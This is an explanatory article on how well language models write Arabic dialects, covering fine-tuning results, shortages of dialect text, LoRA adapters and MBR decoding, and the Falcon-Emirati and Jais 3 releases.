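|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Dialect | 1.884 → 2.071 | 1.306 → 2.185 | 1.495 → 2.210 |
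| Llama 3.1 | Dialect | 1.656 → 1.500 | 1.156 → 1.832 | 1.342 → 1.747 |
| Qwen3 | Dialect | 3.418 → 2.054 | 1.512 → 1.562 | 2.354 → 2.040 |
| Gemma 2 | MSA | 3.423 → 2.117 | 3.417 → 3.819 | 3.128 → 2.654 |
| Llama 3.1 | MSA | 2.660 → 1.666 | 2.576 → 3.088 | 2.468 → 2.040 |
| Qwen3 | MSA | 2.875 → 2.101 | 2.669 → 3.257 | 2.647 → 2.397 |

After training, the models came closer in every row to the variety they were supposed to write, and in every row but one they kept less of the original meaning. Before training, Qwen3 kept most of the meaning when translating into dialect because it stayed close to the MSA original. After training, it still wrote mostly MSA, with an ALDi score of 0.14, but no longer kept the meaning, so its overall rating fell.

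Gemma's translations lost meaning after training. Their adequacy scores lie between 2.0 and 2.2 for every country in both directions, a surprisingly narrow range given how much the dialects differ in difficulty. The two halves of BERTScore suggest that the fine-tuned model was leaving things out. Before training, Gemma's translations from Levantine into MSA scored 0.888 for how well their words matched the human version and 0.886 for how well they covered it. After training, the scores were 0.865 and 0.837, and the same gap appears in every region and both directions.

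The model may have stopped before the end of the dialogue. If it was trained on single lines, it might have stopped after translating the first few, or the researchers may have set a length limit that cut it off. Al Kautsar and colleagues do not discuss the pattern. They conclude that their limited data could not teach the models to separate so many dialects. That may be right, but a fault in the set-up could also have produced some of these low ratings. Reading 20 of the translations would probably show whether it did.

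They also mention that fine-tuning for a particular test brought only limited gains in PalmX 2025, an earlier contest on Arab and Islamic culture. For future work, they recommend using more dialect both in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and in the later training on instructions.

### Where more dialect text could come from

A small set of examples can show a model when to use words it has already learned, but it can't supply vocabulary that was almost absent from the model's training data. To teach that vocabulary, developers need far more dialect text than 350 short conversations, and they have trouble finding it. In *Why every Arab country is racing to build its own large language model* (2025), Al Hassan tells The National that too much Arabic data is "either scraped news or religious text", with everyday conversation and dialect missing.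 She also calls for native speakers to rate models' answers on a large scale, so that developers can use the ratings to train models to give better ones.

Emirati is especially short of text. El-Sir Ali Saad of Umm Al Quwain University told Al Bayan in August 2026 that most Emirati heritage was oral before anyone wrote it down. He also said that models destroy the meaning of local words such as *sanaʿ*, the Emirati code of good manners, by splitting them into fragments. The splitting is probably more a result of the shortage of text than a cause of the models' trouble with Emirati, because models split rare words in every language and still learn what they mean if they see them often enough.

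Developers can make up some of the shortage with synthetic (machine-written) text, usually by translating English text into Arabic, as the makers of Hala did. El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025) argue in *NileChat* that models trained this way often take on the culture of the English source and fail to represent the heritage and values of local communities. Their method combines synthetic text with text retrieved from existing sources, both chosen to suit one community's language, heritage and values. They used it to pre-train NileChat, a model with 3 billion weights for Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic.

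NileChat covers only Egyptian and Moroccan, so it doesn't have to fit 13 dialects into one small model. But these two are also among the easier dialects. People write a great deal in both online, and GPT-5's best strict scores were for Morocco and Egypt. A method that retrieves existing text has much less to retrieve in Emirati or Yemeni.

Another approach gets more out of the data there is. Alali and Issam, in *Maastricht University at AMIYA*, describe an entry to AMIYA, the 2026 contest in dialect writing, for Syrian, Moroccan and Saudi. They fine-tuned a model on dialect text and on English sentences paired with dialect translations, using a technique called LoRA. It leaves the model's original weights *W* as they are and adds a small correction, the product of two narrow tables of numbers:

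*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the correction needs only about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. This kind of correction is called an adapter. It takes little computing power to train and is easy to keep separate, so developers can train several and merge them afterwards.

Alali and Issam also changed how the model picks its answer. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, the model writes several candidate answers, and a program chooses the one that is most similar to the others on average:

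choice = the *y* with the highest average similarity(*y*, *y*′) over all candidates *y*′

This usually removes odd mistakes, but it can also remove good dialect. If seven of ten candidates are close to MSA and three are in good Syrian, it may reject the Syrian ones because they differ from the majority. A dialect-aware version, like the one Alali and Issam used, can offset this by also rewarding candidates for being in the right dialect. They report that both merging adapters and MBR decoding made the output more faithful to the dialect. Some of that improvement may be an artifact of the scoring if they used the same kind of automatic dialect score to pick the answers and to evaluate them.

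Another team in the contest tried several existing models on five dialects. ALLaM worked best for Egyptian, Llama for Moroccan and Palestinian, and Aya for Saudi and Syrian. A developer who needs only one dialect may therefore do better with a model chosen for that dialect than with the one with the best average across dialects.

### Falcon-Emirati

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, focused most closely on a single dialect. It announced a model for Emirati Arabic on 6 October 2026 in *Falcon-Emirati*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The model has 7 billion weights, about the same size as the open models in ArabCulture-Dialogue.

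According to Al Bayan, which carried a report by the news agency WAM the next day, TII started from its general Arabic model, Falcon-H1 Arabic, and used three kinds of data:

- authentic Emirati content
- MSA texts about Emirati culture and heritage
- synthetic data based on language resources designed for the Emirati dialect

The report does not give the amounts, so it is unclear how much of the Emirati data came from Emiratis. The mix matters because a model can learn the customs from MSA texts about pearl diving without learning to speak like an Emirati, and synthetic text repeats the mistakes of the model that generated it.

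TII reports a score of 84.83% on Alyah, a test of Emirati that covers everyday usage, figurative expressions, heritage and poetry. TII says this beat every open Arabic and multilingual model it evaluated, but the claim doesn't cover closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Alyah has 1,173 multiple-choice questions collected from native speakers, so the score corresponds to 995 correct answers, with a sampling error of about one percentage point.

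The score is good evidence that Falcon-Emirati understands Emirati, but it comes from a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't show how well the model writes the dialect. SILMA, for example, was good at choosing replies but bad at writing dialect. TII promises that users will be able to converse with Falcon-Emirati in Emirati, and testing that would require Emiratis to read its answers.

TII had compared the parent model with others more broadly. *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* reports results on ArabCulture and AraDiCE, but neither test includes writing in Emirati.

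TII released Falcon-ASR alongside Falcon-Emirati. It transcribes speech in Emirati, MSA and four European languages. According to TII, it has 1.6 billion weights and beat a model with 30 billion on Emirati speech. Falcon-ASR may matter more for the dialect in the long run than Falcon-Emirati. If most Emirati is spoken and not written, reliable transcription could turn recordings into the training text that developers lack. TII mentions meetings, interviews and subtitles as uses, but doesn't mention creating training text.

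### Jais 3

MBZUAI released its Jais 3 Arabic models nine days after the Falcon-Emirati post. Emarat Al Youm's *«جيس 3».. منظومة ذكاء اصطناعي للكلام والكتابة والوكلاء بـ «العربية»* (2026) reports that the university's Institute of Foundation Models developed them with the company Inception42. The Jais 3 models succeed the Jais 2 family, whose 8-billion-weight model had a strict country score of 0.208.

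The developers of Jais 3 say it understands written and spoken Arabic in its various dialects, transcribes conversations, and prepares documents and presentations, according to *جامعة محمد بن زايد للذكاء الاصطناعي وإنسبشن 42 تطلقان نماذج جيس 3* (2026), on Aletihad's Arabic site. They also say it keeps its language smooth and consistent across dialects and levels of formality throughout a document. Arafa (2026) writes in *Talking your language*, an article in The National, that Jais can transcribe MSA and the dialects of 19 Arab countries.

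That is six more countries than the benchmark covers, but transcription is speech recognition, and a model can transcribe a Yemeni speaker correctly and still answer in MSA. The claim about consistency across dialects is closer to what the named-dialect task measures. The university could easily test it, since it has both the model and the benchmark.

### Where current models stand

The scores that Al Kautsar and colleagues published do not cover Jais 3, Falcon-Emirati or humain-m3, an Arabic model that the Saudi company HUMAIN commissioned from the developer MiniMax (TradeArabia, *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax*, 2026). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them several times. The scores therefore do not show how well current models perform, and newer models may have narrowed the gap reported in 2026 headlines.

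Running the same tests on the new models would answer only part of the question, because the strict country score and the region score work least well for a model built to sound Emirati. Falcon-Emirati would almost certainly get a country score of zero for the Emirates however well it wrote, and full credit on the region score even if it sounded Saudi.

Future scores may also be harder to interpret if models train on the test itself. Al Kautsar and colleagues suggest that developers can use the dialogues for training as well as testing. A model trained on the 283 Emirati dialogues could repeat the annotators' phrasing and get excellent translation scores without being any better at Emirati in general. Developers who train models on the dialogues would need to set some aside for testing, as the researchers seem to have done, and say which ones.
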